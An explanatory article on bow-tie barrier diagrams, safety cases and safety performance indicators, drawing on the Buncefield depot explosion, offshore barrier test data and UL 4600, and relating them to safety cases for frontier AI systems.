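# Bow-tie barrier models for linking safety indicators to the claims of an AI safety case

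## What are a bow-tie diagram, a safety case and a safety indicator?

A bow-tie diagram is a one-page picture of how people can lose control of something dangerous, which measures should prevent that, and which measures should limit the harm if prevention fails. A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. A safety indicator is a number that people monitor to check whether the safety measures still work. All three developed in industries such as oil, chemicals and transport. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) notes that some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have lately taken an interest in safety cases too.

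Safety indicators are hard to connect to a safety case. The manager of a fuel depot may track tank levels, overdue repairs, alarm counts and injury rates, and the operator of an AI chatbot may track refusal rates, classifier flags and user complaints. The safety case is a separate document that argues the operation is safe. When an indicator gets worse, the operator often cannot say which claim in the safety case, if any, has become doubtful. Pilkington, in *How to Use Bow Tie Diagrams*, complains that companies use their hazard studies to design a plant and then stop using them. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, says many organisations cannot show how well they manage their major hazards because they mostly count incidents and near misses.

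### A petrol tank, step by step

A petrol tank overflow at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, shows how a bow-tie diagram works. Early on 11 December 2005, petrol spilled from Tank 912 and the vapour exploded. This account follows the *Buncefield* report by the Competent Authority, the British regulators for major accident hazards. *Lessons Learned from Real World Application of the Bow-tie Method* (Lewis and Smith, 2010) breaks the diagram down into questions, which people who know the plant answer in order.

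They begin with the hazard, which is whatever could cause harm, here the storage of petrol in a tank. A hazard is usually a normal and useful activity, and storing petrol is the depot's purpose. Next they identify the top event, which is what happens when the operator loses control of the hazard, and put it in the centre of the page. Here the top event is petrol escaping from the tank. A high level inside the tank would be too early to use as the top event, because the petrol is still where it should be, and the explosion would be too late, because several measures can still act between the spill and the explosion.

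The diagram shows threats to the left of the top event. These are the causes that could lead to it if nothing intervened. One threat to Tank 912 was a delivery larger than the space left in the tank. Another was an unannounced change in flow. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in one pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. The diagram shows consequences to the right of the top event, such as an explosion, a fire that spreads to other tanks, and fuel in the groundwater.

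Barriers then go on the lines between these points. A preventive barrier stands between a threat and the top event, and a recovery barrier stands between the top event and a consequence. The last step is to ask how each barrier might fail and what keeps it from failing. Anything that weakens a barrier is called a degradation factor. The table lists the main barriers for Tank 912 and the weaknesses that the Competent Authority found in them.

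| Barrier | Type | Intended effect | Degradation factor at Buncefield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level gauge with three alarms, and a supervisor who responds | Preventive | Filling stops in good time | The gauge kept sticking, and nobody established why |
| Independent high-level switch | Preventive | Pipeline valves close automatically and an alarm sounds | Nobody had fitted the padlock that held the switch's test lever in the working position |
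| Bund (a retaining wall around the tank) | Recovery | Spilled liquid stays near the tank | The joints lacked waterstops, and their sealant could not resist fire |
| Drains and catchment areas | Recovery | Escaped liquid stays on the site | Poor design and maintenance |

The three alarms count as one barrier because they all depended on the same gauge, and industry rules require barriers to be independent. At 03:05 that gauge froze while the tank kept filling, so the level on the screen never reached any of the alarm points. The switch, which was set higher, did not act either. By 05:37 petrol was pouring from the roof vents, and the vapour spread into a cloud about 360 metres across. Someone pressed the fire alarm at 06:01, which started the firewater pump, a measure on the right-hand side of the diagram. A spark from the pump probably set off the explosion. It injured more than 40 people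 but killed nobody, and the fire burned for five days.

Lewis and Smith then ask which tasks keep each barrier working, who does them, and how anyone checks. They consider a bow tie unfinished without those answers, because it shows only the controls in place on one day.

### What the simplification loses

Pilkington describes the bow tie as two older techniques joined at the top event. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could produce it. It connects the failures with AND gates, where every input must occur, and OR gates, where any one input is enough. An event tree works forwards from the event, branching at each safety measure according to whether it works or fails. If analysts give every input and branch a probability, they can calculate how likely each outcome is.

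A fault tree turned on its side and attached to an event tree has the outline of a bow tie, but much more inside it. Two industry bodies, the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) and the Energy Institute (EI), explain the difference in *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018). Threats on a bow tie act like the inputs to an OR gate, since any of them can bring about the top event. Each barrier hides an AND gate: something calls on the barrier, and the barrier fails. For the two threats to Tank 912, the left half of the diagram comes to this:

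*Overflow = (oversized delivery AND gauge alarms fail AND switch fails) OR (unannounced rise in flow AND gauge alarms fail AND switch fails)*

This form shows that the same two barriers guard against both threats, so one missing padlock weakens both lines. A bow tie gives each line its own row of boxes, and a reader can easily mistake the two barriers for four separate ones. The drawing also doesn't show how the barriers affect one another. At Buncefield the gauge was unreliable and the switch was often inoperable, and each fault made the depot more dependent on the other device. The Competent Authority criticised managers for never examining the two together. Lewis and Smith accept that other methods are better for complex relationships between controls.

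The right half of a bow tie leaves out the branches of an event tree on which a barrier succeeds. It also leaves out conditions that are not barriers, such as wind direction or the timing of ignition, which an event tree can include. At Buncefield, still air let the cloud spread gradually over the neighbouring sites, and the explosion came early on a Sunday, when the industrial estate next door was quiet. Both conditions strongly affected the harm, but neither would appear on a bow tie.

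An ordinary bow tie leaves out probabilities. Lewis and Smith approve, calling the method "wholly qualitative" and arguing that most attempts to put numbers on it miss its purpose, which is to show how management keeps the controls in working order. CCPS and EI also treat the bow tie as qualitative, but point out that some software already uses it as the starting point for layer of protection analysis, a simplified calculation of the risk that remains with the barriers in place. Lewis and Smith's position is too limited for anyone who wants to know how much a bad reading should change an estimate of risk. The diagram can show where a weakness is, but the size of the weakness has to be estimated another way. The British Ministry of Defence raises a related objection in ASEMS Online's *Bow-Tie Diagram*, a guidance page for its safety staff. It says the technique offers no framework for judging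 whether the chosen safeguards are sufficient.

Because bow ties are simplified, operators, managers and members of the public can follow them, whereas fault trees are mainly of use to specialists. Lewis and Smith describe an oil and gas company that sketched bow ties by hand at public meetings to explain how it would control the dangers of drilling for sour gas near other people's land. CCPS and EI are clear that the bow-tie method does not identify hazards, so someone has to list them first.

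### Where the method came from

Nobody has established who drew the first bow tie. The usual account begins with 1979 course notes on hazard analysis from Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British chemicals company. CCPS and EI connect the notes with a lecture at the University of Queensland in Australia. Lewis and Smith say more cautiously that the university presented an "adaptation" of the notes. Pilkington adds that people may first have called the drawings butterfly diagrams, and that David Gill of ICI is thought to have developed the method and given it its present name.

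An unsigned encyclopedia entry, *Bow-tie diagram*, gives a rival account. Its writer, who claims to be the originator, says the diagram was invented in a class at the Ballarat College of Advanced Education, also in Australia, in 1979 or 1980. When the class did not understand an explanation of how damage comes about, the lecturer drew a circle for the event, in this case the start of a fall, then added circles for its possible causes on the left and its possible results on the right. Someone remarked that it looked like a bow tie. Students from ICI's Melbourne office were present, and the writer presumes that they took the drawing back with them. Others credit this drawing to Derek Viner. Archive entries in Victorian Collections, an online catalogue, confirm that Viner coordinated the course and that its first students arrived in 1979. This makes the setting credible, but it is not evidence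 that the diagram was invented there, and a class held in 1980 would have been too late to influence notes written in 1979.

The later history is better documented. In 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, concluded that companies understood far too little about the hazards of their own operations. Shell paid for research at the universities of Leiden and Manchester in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and according to Pilkington this work developed the bow tie further. It also produced the "Swiss cheese" model, in which barriers are slices with shifting holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. Wolters Kluwer, a software vendor, says Shell made the bow tie a company standard in the early 1990s. Lewis and Smith write that Shell did so because it wanted assurance that suitable controls were in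 place at all its operations worldwide. By the end of the decade many other companies used the method, and some British chemical sites now include bow ties in the safety reports they submit to regulators.

### Safety case, claim and evidence

Those reports are related to the safety case. Buhl and colleagues distinguish four components of a safety case: the objectives that the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The system is presumed unsafe at the start, and the developer has to argue otherwise. A list of tests passed or standards followed is not a safety case, because the developer must still explain why those results make the system safe enough.

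A safety case for Tank 912 might argue that the depot can fill the tank with petrol by pipeline, at stated flow rates, without unacceptable risk. A claim is a statement that must be true for the argument to hold, for instance that the high-level switch will close the valves before petrol reaches the roof vents. Evidence for this claim could be the record of a test in which a technician raised the switch and the valves closed. An indicator could be the share of such tests that fail each quarter.

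An AI safety case has the same structure. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for a widely available general-purpose model. The objective of their example is that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year. The claims are that the model lacks various dangerous capabilities, and the evidence includes evaluation results and reports from outside testers who tried to make the model misbehave. They offer the sketch as an illustration and do not suggest that such a case would be sound.

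They also acknowledge critics who think that safety cases create false assurance, a view that Buncefield partly supports. The depot's operator had claimed in a safety report that the site complied with industry codes. Those codes required bund joints to be impermeable and fire-resistant, but the joints were neither. Staff had seen some of them leak, but nobody connected the leaks to the claim of compliance.

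### Leading and lagging indicators

HSE divides indicators into two kinds. A leading indicator comes from routine checks that people are carrying out the important safety activities as intended. A lagging indicator records the times a safety measure failed to deliver its intended result, including near misses as well as accidents. For the high-level switch, the share of scheduled tests that technicians complete on time would be leading, and the number of times the switch failed to act on a high level would be lagging. HSE advises companies to set one of each for every critical control system, which it calls "dual assurance".

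Buncefield shows why using only leading or only lagging indicators can mislead. Technicians tested the switch periodically, so a count of completed tests could have looked good while the lever was in the wrong position after each one. A better leading indicator would have recorded the state in which they left the switch. A lagging indicator would have been enough for the gauge, which stuck 14 times between 31 August and 11 December 2005, about once a week. The supervisors did not record this in the defects log, and the operations manager did not know how often it happened.

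Some familiar safety measures, such as injury rates, do not correspond to any barrier on the diagram. CCPS and EI report that the fatality rate among large oil and gas producers fell by an order of magnitude while insured losses from major accidents did not fall. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) therefore warns companies not to infer from lost-time injuries whether a major accident is developing. It adds that even well-chosen indicators, leading or lagging, do not predict the future, which usefully corrects HSE's talk of early warning. An indicator can show that a barrier is weak now, but the consequences of that weakness depend on what the barrier was meant to stop.

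A bow tie is useful to a safety case because it supplies the middle of a chain that runs from indicator to barrier to claim to risk. Safety engineers call a measurement that has a threshold and belongs to a particular claim a safety performance indicator (SPI). At Buncefield, a count of the gauge's failures would have cast doubt on the gauge alarms, then on the claim that supervisors would be warned before the tank was full, and finally on the estimated chance of a spill. The supervisors knew the gauge was sticking because they had been freeing it themselves. But the depot had no system for senior managers to monitor its key safety parameters, so nobody worked out what the failures meant for the claim or the risk.

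## What counts as a barrier, and how has industry monitored barriers?

To use the kind of knowledge the Buncefield supervisors had about their gauge, a company must first decide which of its safety measures are barriers, because an indicator attached to anything else cannot show that a barrier has weakened. In their 2018 book, CCPS and EI tried to settle this for the process industries (chemicals, oil and gas). They published it as a "concept book", their label for books on techniques that are not yet standard practice or on which the industry has not agreed. Its rules are non-binding advice from experienced practitioners.

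### Effective, independent and auditable

Under these rules a barrier must be effective, independent and auditable. A preventive barrier is effective if it can stop the threat completely without help from another barrier. The requirement is looser to the right of the top event, where a barrier may either stop the consequence or make it less severe (Boult, Rowe and McCulloch, 2020, *Driving quality and consistency in barrier management*). A barrier is independent if it relies on neither the threat nor any other barrier on the same line. For example, a pump that runs on mains electricity is not a barrier against a power cut. A barrier is auditable if someone can check whether it works.

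British offshore operators write performance standards against which their safety-critical equipment can be checked. An independent inspector watches tests, examines the hardware and reads the maintenance records. Stanley (2026), in *Safety Case Management in the United Kingdom Offshore Industry*, gives the examples of a valve that must close fully within 30 seconds of an emergency signal and a shutdown system that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 demands. Standards like these make indicators possible because everyone can agree on what counts as a failure.

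Active barriers must also detect a condition, decide what to do and act. CCPS and EI introduced this rule because many bow ties show a single piece of equipment as a barrier. An emergency shutdown valve, for example, is only a complete barrier when combined with a pressure sensor and a logic controller. At Buncefield, the supervisor was supposed to decide and act on what the gauge detected, so the frozen gauge disabled the whole barrier. Passive barriers, such as a bund or a firewall, work without detecting anything. The rule for active barriers is harder to apply when a trained model makes the decision.

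The rules make diagrams much shorter. CCPS and EI reproduce a drilling contractor's bow tie for keeping control of an oil well, which has 20 preventive and 32 recovery barriers. They expect one to five barriers on each threat line. Their own example, for excess pressure in process equipment, has four, or five if the control system and the operator's alarm use separate instruments. The contractor's totals are for the whole diagram, so they are not directly comparable. If 20 preventive barriers were spread over five threats, each would have only four. The contractor's mistake was to include everything connected with the top event. Managers who see 52 barriers may conclude that an accident cannot happen. *Barrier Diagram (bow tie) Quality Issues for Operating Managers* (2013) describes the same mistake as an overestimate of "barrier depth".

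Independence is the hardest of these properties to judge from a drawing. Stanley writes that people in the industry assume it, although the 2010 Macondo well blowout in the Gulf of Mexico gave them reason not to. *Barrier Diagram (bow tie) Quality Issues for Operating Managers* warns that even barriers that share no equipment may depend on one another through the company's management or safety culture. If one overstretched maintenance team looks after both a gauge and a switch, the two can deteriorate together, so a bad reading on one barrier is a reason to inspect the other.

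### Why training and audits are not barriers

CCPS and EI do not count training, audits, inspection or maintenance as barriers, although many bow ties show them that way, because none of them can stop a threat. For example, a supervisor can keep petrol in a tank by stopping the flow when an alarm sounds, and training makes it more likely that the supervisor will respond correctly. Training also supports many barriers at once, so counting it as an extra barrier on every line of a diagram would break the independence rule. Boult and colleagues advise against any barrier whose name contains words such as "training", "competency", "policy" or "procedures".

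These activities are degradation controls, which keep degradation factors from weakening a barrier. CCPS and EI give the example of an automatic trip that shuts off the flow into a tank when the liquid gets very high, much as the switch at Buncefield should have done. The trip may fail because nobody inspects or tests it, and the control for this is a maintenance plan for safety-critical devices. It may fail because a technician puts it back into service wrongly after a test, as happened with the missing padlock at Buncefield. The controls for this are competent staff and complete written procedures. Workers may also cause a spill while removing the equipment, which a permit-to-work system should prevent by requiring written authorisation for the job.

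CCPS and EI add the possibility that nobody identified the need for a trip. This fits the scheme poorly, since a trip that nobody installed cannot degrade. The omission is a gap in the original hazard study, and an indicator attached to an existing barrier would never reveal it.

Showing every degradation control beside every barrier would clutter the diagram, so CCPS and EI leave most of them to the company's safety management system. They draw a control only where it is especially important to a particular barrier, such as the competence of an operator who controls a heat-producing chemical reaction. A company that wants more detail can draw a second bow tie with competence in the position of a barrier and its own degradation factors.

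Other safety specialists use the word "barrier" more broadly. Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues (2019) explain in *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?* that engineers mean a physical thing that stops or slows an accident, whereas the Swiss cheese model, which a psychologist developed, also covers training, procedures and work permits. CCPS and EI reproduce a Swiss cheese drawing of the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery that shows 17 problems with hardware and management, and point out that not all of them were failed barriers. The narrower meaning is more useful for choosing indicators, because the share of trips that fail a test relates directly to one barrier, while the share of staff who have completed their training has some bearing on many.

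### Strength, condition and scores

CCPS and EI distinguish a barrier's inherent strength, which is how effective it is in the state its designers intended, from its condition, which is its state at a particular time. They do so because a barrier in perfect repair can still be a poor one. In the Swiss cheese model, strength is the number of holes in the slice and condition is their size, which grows as the barrier degrades.

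Barrier integrity, the probability that a barrier does its job when needed, depends on both strength and condition. At Buncefield, the bund had a weak design because its joints lacked waterstops, and the high-level switch was in bad condition because its padlock was missing. Many routine indicators, such as the number of overdue inspections, measure only condition. If inspectors had visited the bund on schedule, that indicator would have looked perfect despite the bund's weak design.

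CCPS and EI suggest showing each barrier's condition with a colour code that a major oil and gas company has used successfully. Green means the barrier is in place and effective, yellow that it is working below its intended level, and red that it is missing or unavailable. White means the company has no current information, which keeps people from mistaking an unchecked barrier for a sound one. Black can mark a barrier that staff have switched off.

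Some companies went further and gave each barrier a numerical score, but later abandoned the practice. CCPS and EI give practical reasons. Someone has to decide whether to score the sensor, the logic and the valve separately, how much weight each should have, and how many points to deduct when one of them deteriorates. Building such a system and scoring every barrier takes a lot of time, and staff may learn to game it. CCPS and EI would rather people used review meetings to discuss whether the threats have changed, what condition the barriers are in, whether it is safe to continue, whether the site needs temporary barriers, and which repairs should come first.

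These are good reasons to distrust points that depend on somebody's choice of weights, but not numbers in general. A failure rate from valve tests involves no such weights. Colours are also imprecise. A yellow barrier might fail once in fifty demands or once in three, so a company that wants to know how far its risk has risen still needs probabilities.

### Live dashboards and incident reports

Several companies are building dashboards that automatically update the colours on a bow tie using data from other computer systems. CCPS and EI call this "the holy grail" but warn readers to take care. A good dashboard lets a manager see at a glance when several barriers on one line are degraded and helps maintenance planners decide what to repair first.

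Each colour on such a dashboard reflects the barrier's state when someone last entered data, which could be months or years ago. Many barriers are unsuited to continuous monitoring because someone has to inspect or test them, for example by measuring how far a pipe wall has corroded or running a fire pump to see how much water it delivers. Viewers often do not know how the software combines many readings into one colour, and they cannot tell whether a barrier is close to the boundary between two colours. Dashboards also do not normally show which of the degraded barriers matters most.

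SBM Offshore, which designs and operates floating oil production vessels, has an answer to the last of these problems. According to Boult and colleagues, one of whom works for the company, it treats a barrier as critical if losing it would noticeably increase the risk or leave the vessel one more failure away from a significant increase. The company wants staff to see the current condition of every critical barrier, or how uncertain that condition is. In 2020 it had not yet completed a proof of concept and could not show that a live display makes a vessel safer. It did have evidence that standard templates save work, since its teams produced 23 bow ties in five days, compared with 10 to 15 in the same time previously.

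Maintenance records may not suit the purpose either. Stanley estimates, from anecdotal evidence, that a typical British offshore installation lists about 9,000 items as safety-critical. A large portion of these have no defined safety function, and the records often do not correspond to the threat lines on the bow tie. Formal inspections do not solve this problem, because equipment can fail between them. Stanley proposes rearranging the records into a small bow tie for each main piece of equipment and revising the expected failure rates as new maintenance data arrive (Bayesian updating).

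Incident reports also show how barriers performed when something went wrong, but there are often too many for people to read. Ricketts (2025), in *Enhancing Bowtie Hazard Analysis*, trained a language model to find the barriers mentioned in free-text reports and classify how well each had worked. In reports about lithium batteries, the model's output pointed to areas where barriers had been effective or ineffective, and to situations that seemed to have no barrier. Ricketts assessed the output qualitatively. Even if the model read every report correctly, the reports alone would not be enough to calculate a failure rate, because people seldom write one when a barrier works and nothing happens, so the total number of demands on the barrier is unknown.

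### Choosing what to count

For a long time companies treated injury rates as a sign of how well they controlled major hazards, and Swuste and colleagues write that some people still do. The Texas City explosion did much to discredit the practice. *Thinking about process safety* (Hopkins, 2009) explains that most injuries and deaths at work come from falls, vehicle accidents and similar hazards that may have little to do with the chemical process, so an injury rate mainly measures how well a company manages those hazards. Hopkins describes this as one of the primary conclusions of the major accident reports of the time. The Baker panel reviewed BP's American refineries after the explosion and reached the same conclusion, which Keim, testifying for the American Petroleum Institute (API), summarised as "excellence in personnel safety statistics is no indication of process safety performance".

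HSE's 2006 guide offers a procedure for finding better indicators, which pairs a leading with a lagging indicator for each critical control system. The company first defines success for the system. For inspection and maintenance, success could mean that no safety-critical equipment fails because of wear, and the lagging indicator is then the number of such failures. Next the company identifies the activities that must go right to achieve this and sets a leading indicator for each, such as the percentage of safety-critical equipment inspected on schedule. Each leading indicator has a tolerance, the point at which senior managers must hear about a problem. HSE wants the management team, not the person responsible for the activity, to set the tolerance. The OECD's *Guidance on Developing Safety Performance Indicators For Industry* has a seven-step version that builds on British companies' work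 with HSE.

A pair of indicators is most informative when they conflict. If the leading indicators look good but failures keep happening, HSE concludes that the control system is probably ineffective, because people are doing the wrong activities on schedule. If the leading indicators look bad but there are few failures, HSE suspects that the company is measuring an activity too far removed from the control that matters. The second conclusion is risky for rare events. A site that neglects its high-level trip may go years without an overflow because nobody fills the tank high enough to need the trip. HSE also observes that chance often determines whether a failure has minor or catastrophic results. Before dropping a leading indicator, a company should check how many times the control has been needed.

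HSE's guide also does not match the later rules, because its control systems include permits to work, maintenance and staff competence, which CCPS and EI would class as degradation controls. A bad result for maintenance means that some barriers may be weakening, but does not show which ones. Setting a pair of indicators for each barrier avoids this problem but requires collecting more data, and HSE warns that busy managers soon lose interest in a long list of indicators.

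The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, asked for a national standard in response to its Texas City findings. CSB's *Status Change Summary* records that the board wanted API and the United Steelworkers union to lead the work jointly. Keim's slides show that the three labour organisations on the drafting committee withdrew in August 2009. API published the standard, Recommended Practice 754, in April 2010 and issued a third edition in 2021.

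API's *Recommended Practice 754* has four tiers of indicators. Tier 1 covers the more serious releases of material from process equipment, and Tier 2 covers the less serious ones. Tier 3 covers challenges to safety systems, such as when a tank's high-level trip has to act. Tier 4 covers operating discipline and the management system, and could include the share of trip tests that are overdue. According to the standard, Tiers 1 and 2 are suitable for nationwide public reporting, while Tiers 3 and 4 are for internal use at each site.

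Only the upper two tiers have standard definitions. Companies define their own indicators for Tiers 3 and 4, which cover barriers and what supports them. Outsiders can therefore compare how much refineries leak, but not how well their barriers work. The Tier 3 and 4 indicators may not be useful even to the companies that define them, and a workshop described in CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics* teaches companies to test whether an indicator has any "leading value".

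### Two decades of barrier tests in Norway

Norway does collect comparable barrier data. In the late 1990s, unions and regulators feared that offshore work was becoming more dangerous, while company managers insisted that safety had never been better. *Risk Level project in Norwegian oil and gas* (Vinnem, 2025) describes how the regulator began an annual statistical report to establish the facts, and both sides soon accepted its figures. Operators send the results of their routine tests to the regulator, now called Havtil (the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority), which has 21 years of data for most barriers.

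The table gives selected results from Havtil (2026). The failure rate is an average across facilities, with each facility weighted equally. The norm is the industry's own limit for the share of tests that may fail.

| Equipment tested | Average tests per facility, 2025 | Failure rate, 2025 | Long-run failure rate | Industry norm | Facilities above the norm, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire detection | 452 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1% | 3 of 73 |
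| Gas detection | 238 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1% | 10 of 73 |
| Riser emergency shutdown valve (isolates the pipe between seabed and platform) | 19 | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1% | 9 of 70 |
| Downhole safety valve (shuts off the well below the surface) | 86 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2% | 26 of 85 |
| Blowdown valve (releases pressure from process equipment) | 50 | 1.4% | 2.0% | 1% | 20 of 65 |
| Pressure safety valve | 71 | 2.5% | 2.3% | 4% | 14 of 71 |
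| Deluge valve (supplies water to fight a fire) | 27 | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1% | 12 of 73 |

On average, detectors easily meet the norm, but several kinds of valve do not. Results also vary widely between facilities. Downhole safety valves met their norm on average in 2025, but 26 of the 85 facilities that tested them did not, so a safety case that relied on the national average would be wrong for those 26.

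The number of tests matters as much as the failure rate. A facility that tests its fire detectors 452 times can record four failures and stay within the 1% norm. A facility that tests its riser valves 19 times exceeds 5% with a single failure. Even if those valves fail only 1% of the time, the facility would record at least one failure in about one year out of six. One bad year is therefore weak evidence that a facility's riser valves are unreliable. Long-run averages are stronger evidence, and they have been above the norm at 33 facilities for riser valves since 2007 and at 43 for blowdown valves since 2005.

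These tests also cover parts of barriers more often than whole barriers. A fire detector, for example, is only the part that detects the fire. A part's failure rate can understate the barrier's. If a sensor, a logic controller and a valve each failed independently in 1% of demands, a barrier that needs all three would fail in about 3%. A part's failure rate can also overstate the barrier's because, as Stanley notes, the failure of a single gas detector need not disable the detection system. Judging barrier integrity from test results therefore requires knowing how the parts fit together.

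Havtil reports that the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed facilities nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, and that several facilities did not complete safety-critical maintenance on their own schedules. Over the same year, the three-year average failure rate for blowdown valves in tests fell to its lowest level since at least 2011, although results for riser valves and deluge valves got worse. The effects of postponed maintenance may take time to appear in tests, or the postponed jobs may matter little to blowdown valves. We cannot tell which from the published totals, because they do not link the overdue work to particular barriers.

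### Do barrier indicators predict or prevent accidents?

There is very little evidence that barrier indicators predict major accidents. JPT's *Major Accident Indicators in High-Risk Industries* reports on a review of 174 documents, initiated by the Norwegian regulator. The reviewers found a lack of documented relationships between indicators and major accident risk, and of proven effects from using the indicators. Swuste and colleagues likewise found little empirical research. They point out that if the bow tie is a correct model, leading and lagging indicators should be connected, since an accident moves across the diagram from left to right, but nobody had demonstrated this connection.

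A larger body of research deals with everyday workplace safety. *Scoping Review of the Effectiveness of Leading Indicators for Improving Safety Outcomes* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) found 48 studies that compared leading indicators with results such as injuries and near misses. In 27 studies, at least some leading indicators were associated with better results. The effect was unclear in 20, and one found no effect. All 48 were observational, so they cannot show that the indicators caused the improvement, and the reviewers judged more than 80% to have a moderate or high risk of bias. Most studies dealt with new procedures, safety culture or mixtures of indicators, and construction was the most common industry. They give building firms weak evidence that leading indicators help, but provide almost no evidence on whether valve tests predict explosions.

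Norway's data do not fill the gap. Incidents that could have led to a major accident fell from a peak of 120 in 2002 to between 30 and 40 a year recently, but too much else changed for anyone to credit the monitoring. Vinnem, who helped to develop the project's methods, reports that most indicators improved until about 2013 and then levelled off, and that the share of barrier results outside the norms has also been flat for ten years. He thinks falling oil prices probably contributed to the lack of progress, but he has not established a causal link. The incident counts are also a poor test of the barriers in question because they include events such as gas leaks, and most of the equipment in the table acts only after a leak has begun. A fall in leaks means that a deluge valve is needed less often, but it doesn't show whether the valve works.

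By Havtil's definition, no major accident has occurred on a Norwegian offshore facility since 1990, so there are no major accidents to compare with two decades of barrier tests.

The case for barrier indicators therefore rests mostly on engineering reasoning rather than statistical studies. If a riser valve does not close in a test, it would probably not have closed in a fire that day, so the platform had less protection than its safety case assumed. How much less depends on how often the valve has to close and which other barriers would still have worked, and the test record contains neither.

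## How does an indicator support or refute a claim in a safety case?

A failed valve test affects a safety case only if someone has decided which claim the test concerns and how many failures the claim allows. Engineers working on self-driving vehicles have thought about this link in detail, because nobody can test every road situation before launch and some claims will turn out to be false in use. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), usually known as UL 4600, is a safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It describes what a safety case should cover, but its publisher warns that meeting the requirements may not be enough.

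Regulators have since adopted similar ideas. In June 2026, a United Nations forum agreed on the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, which is built around a safety case (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must also keep monitoring the vehicles' performance after deployment (UN News, 2026).

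### Koopman's definition, part by part

UL 4600 originally described a safety performance indicator (SPI) as a performance metric specifically related to safety. This was loose enough for engineers to call almost any number an SPI. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, by Philip Koopman, the standard's main author, and fellow engineer Aaron Kane (2021), gives a stricter definition. It defines an SPI as a metric that is based on evidence, has a threshold and relates to a particular claim in the safety case.

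The metric can describe the vehicle, such as incidents per million kilometres, or the work behind it, such as maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs. It must rest on evidence, meaning that its values are measured, so a failure rate calculated from theory does not qualify. The threshold turns the metric into a statement that is true or false. The statement supports the claim if it is true, but if it is false, which engineers call an SPI violation, the claim is false too.

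Without a threshold, nobody can tell whether a reading is good or bad. Koopman and Kane imagine a camera that misses 1% of objects. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the vehicle's other sensors detect and where the vehicle drives, so the safety case has to specify both before anyone can choose a threshold.

A bad reading can refute a claim only if the indicator is linked to one. Passengers like a vehicle that corners smoothly, so smoothness is a useful performance indicator, but it may have little to do with crashes. Koopman and Kane treat anything outside the safety case as unrelated to safety by definition, which depends on the safety case being complete. If jerky cornering did predict crashes and nobody had written a claim about it, the definition would exclude a useful warning. UL 4600 partly makes up for this with a clause on using other data to check and improve the safety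 performance indicators.

The gauge at Buncefield stuck 14 times in just over three months. That count is a metric with evidence, but the definition of an SPI also requires a threshold and a claim in the safety case. Suppose the safety case had claimed that the gauge would warn supervisors before the tank was full, and had tolerated one sticking a year. The SPI would have become false the second time the gauge stuck.

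### What a violation means

Koopman and Kane take a violation of a safety performance indicator (SPI) to show that a claim the engineers thought was always true was false in a situation the vehicle met. The engineers may have overlooked a reason why the claim could fail, or made a wrong assumption about the world. Edge Case Research (2020), a safety company, says the purposes of SPIs include checking whether the assumptions in the safety case are true and whether field data look as expected.

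A violation therefore does not have to stop the vehicle. Suppose a camera fails to detect a pedestrian, but the radar does and the vehicle brakes normally. The vehicle doesn't need to do anything more, but the engineers may have to revise their claim about the camera. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that claims about single components can fail fairly often without harm because other safety measures compensate. A violation of the top claim, that the vehicle as a whole is safe, usually means that an accident has happened.

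Some violations show up only in data from a whole fleet. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. A thousand cars that each drive 100,000 kilometres a year cover that distance in one year, whereas a single car would need a thousand years. When one car has such an incident, it may be the one the safety case allowed for, and the operator has to check the whole fleet's history to find out.

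Even the fleet's record is hard to interpret, because the number of incidents varies by chance. If the true rate is one incident per 100 million kilometres, a fleet that drives that far will still have two or more incidents about 26% of the time, and four or more about 2% of the time. So two incidents are weak evidence against the claim and four are strong evidence. An indicator can refute a claim that something never happens, but "refute" is too strong a word for a claim about a rate unless the threshold allows for chance.

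Good readings are weaker evidence than bad ones. Ratiu and colleagues note that a claim can be false while its SPI remains true. For example, a camera might be unable to detect pedestrians in fog, but if the fleet has not yet driven in fog, the SPI will not show the problem. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) states that an SPI in a purely verbal safety case can only refute a claim or leave it unchanged. Engineers can count a long run of good readings as support for the claim only when they review the case.

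### The argument behind the indicators

Ratiu and colleagues wrote out the argument for using SPIs, which UL 4600 leaves largely unstated. Their top claim is that the SPIs keep a safety case valid throughout the product's life. For this to be true, engineers must choose a sufficient set of SPIs, learn of violations and analyse them in time, and respond effectively. They may respond by correcting the safety case, changing the software or its training data, or restricting operations, for instance by lowering speeds or, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet.

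They then looked for ways each part could fail and proposed "meta-SPIs", which monitor whether the SPIs themselves work. The table gives one example for each part.

| Part of the argument | How it could fail | Meta-SPI that would reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|
| The SPIs cover the safety case well enough | The world is too varied for any set of SPIs to catch every false claim | A loss occurs although no SPI on a lower-level claim was violated |
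| Engineers analyse violations in time | Reports arrive faster than engineers can deal with them | An SPI is violated again before analysis of its last violation is complete |
| The response prevents harm | The response comes too late or does not work | An SPI is violated again after the response |

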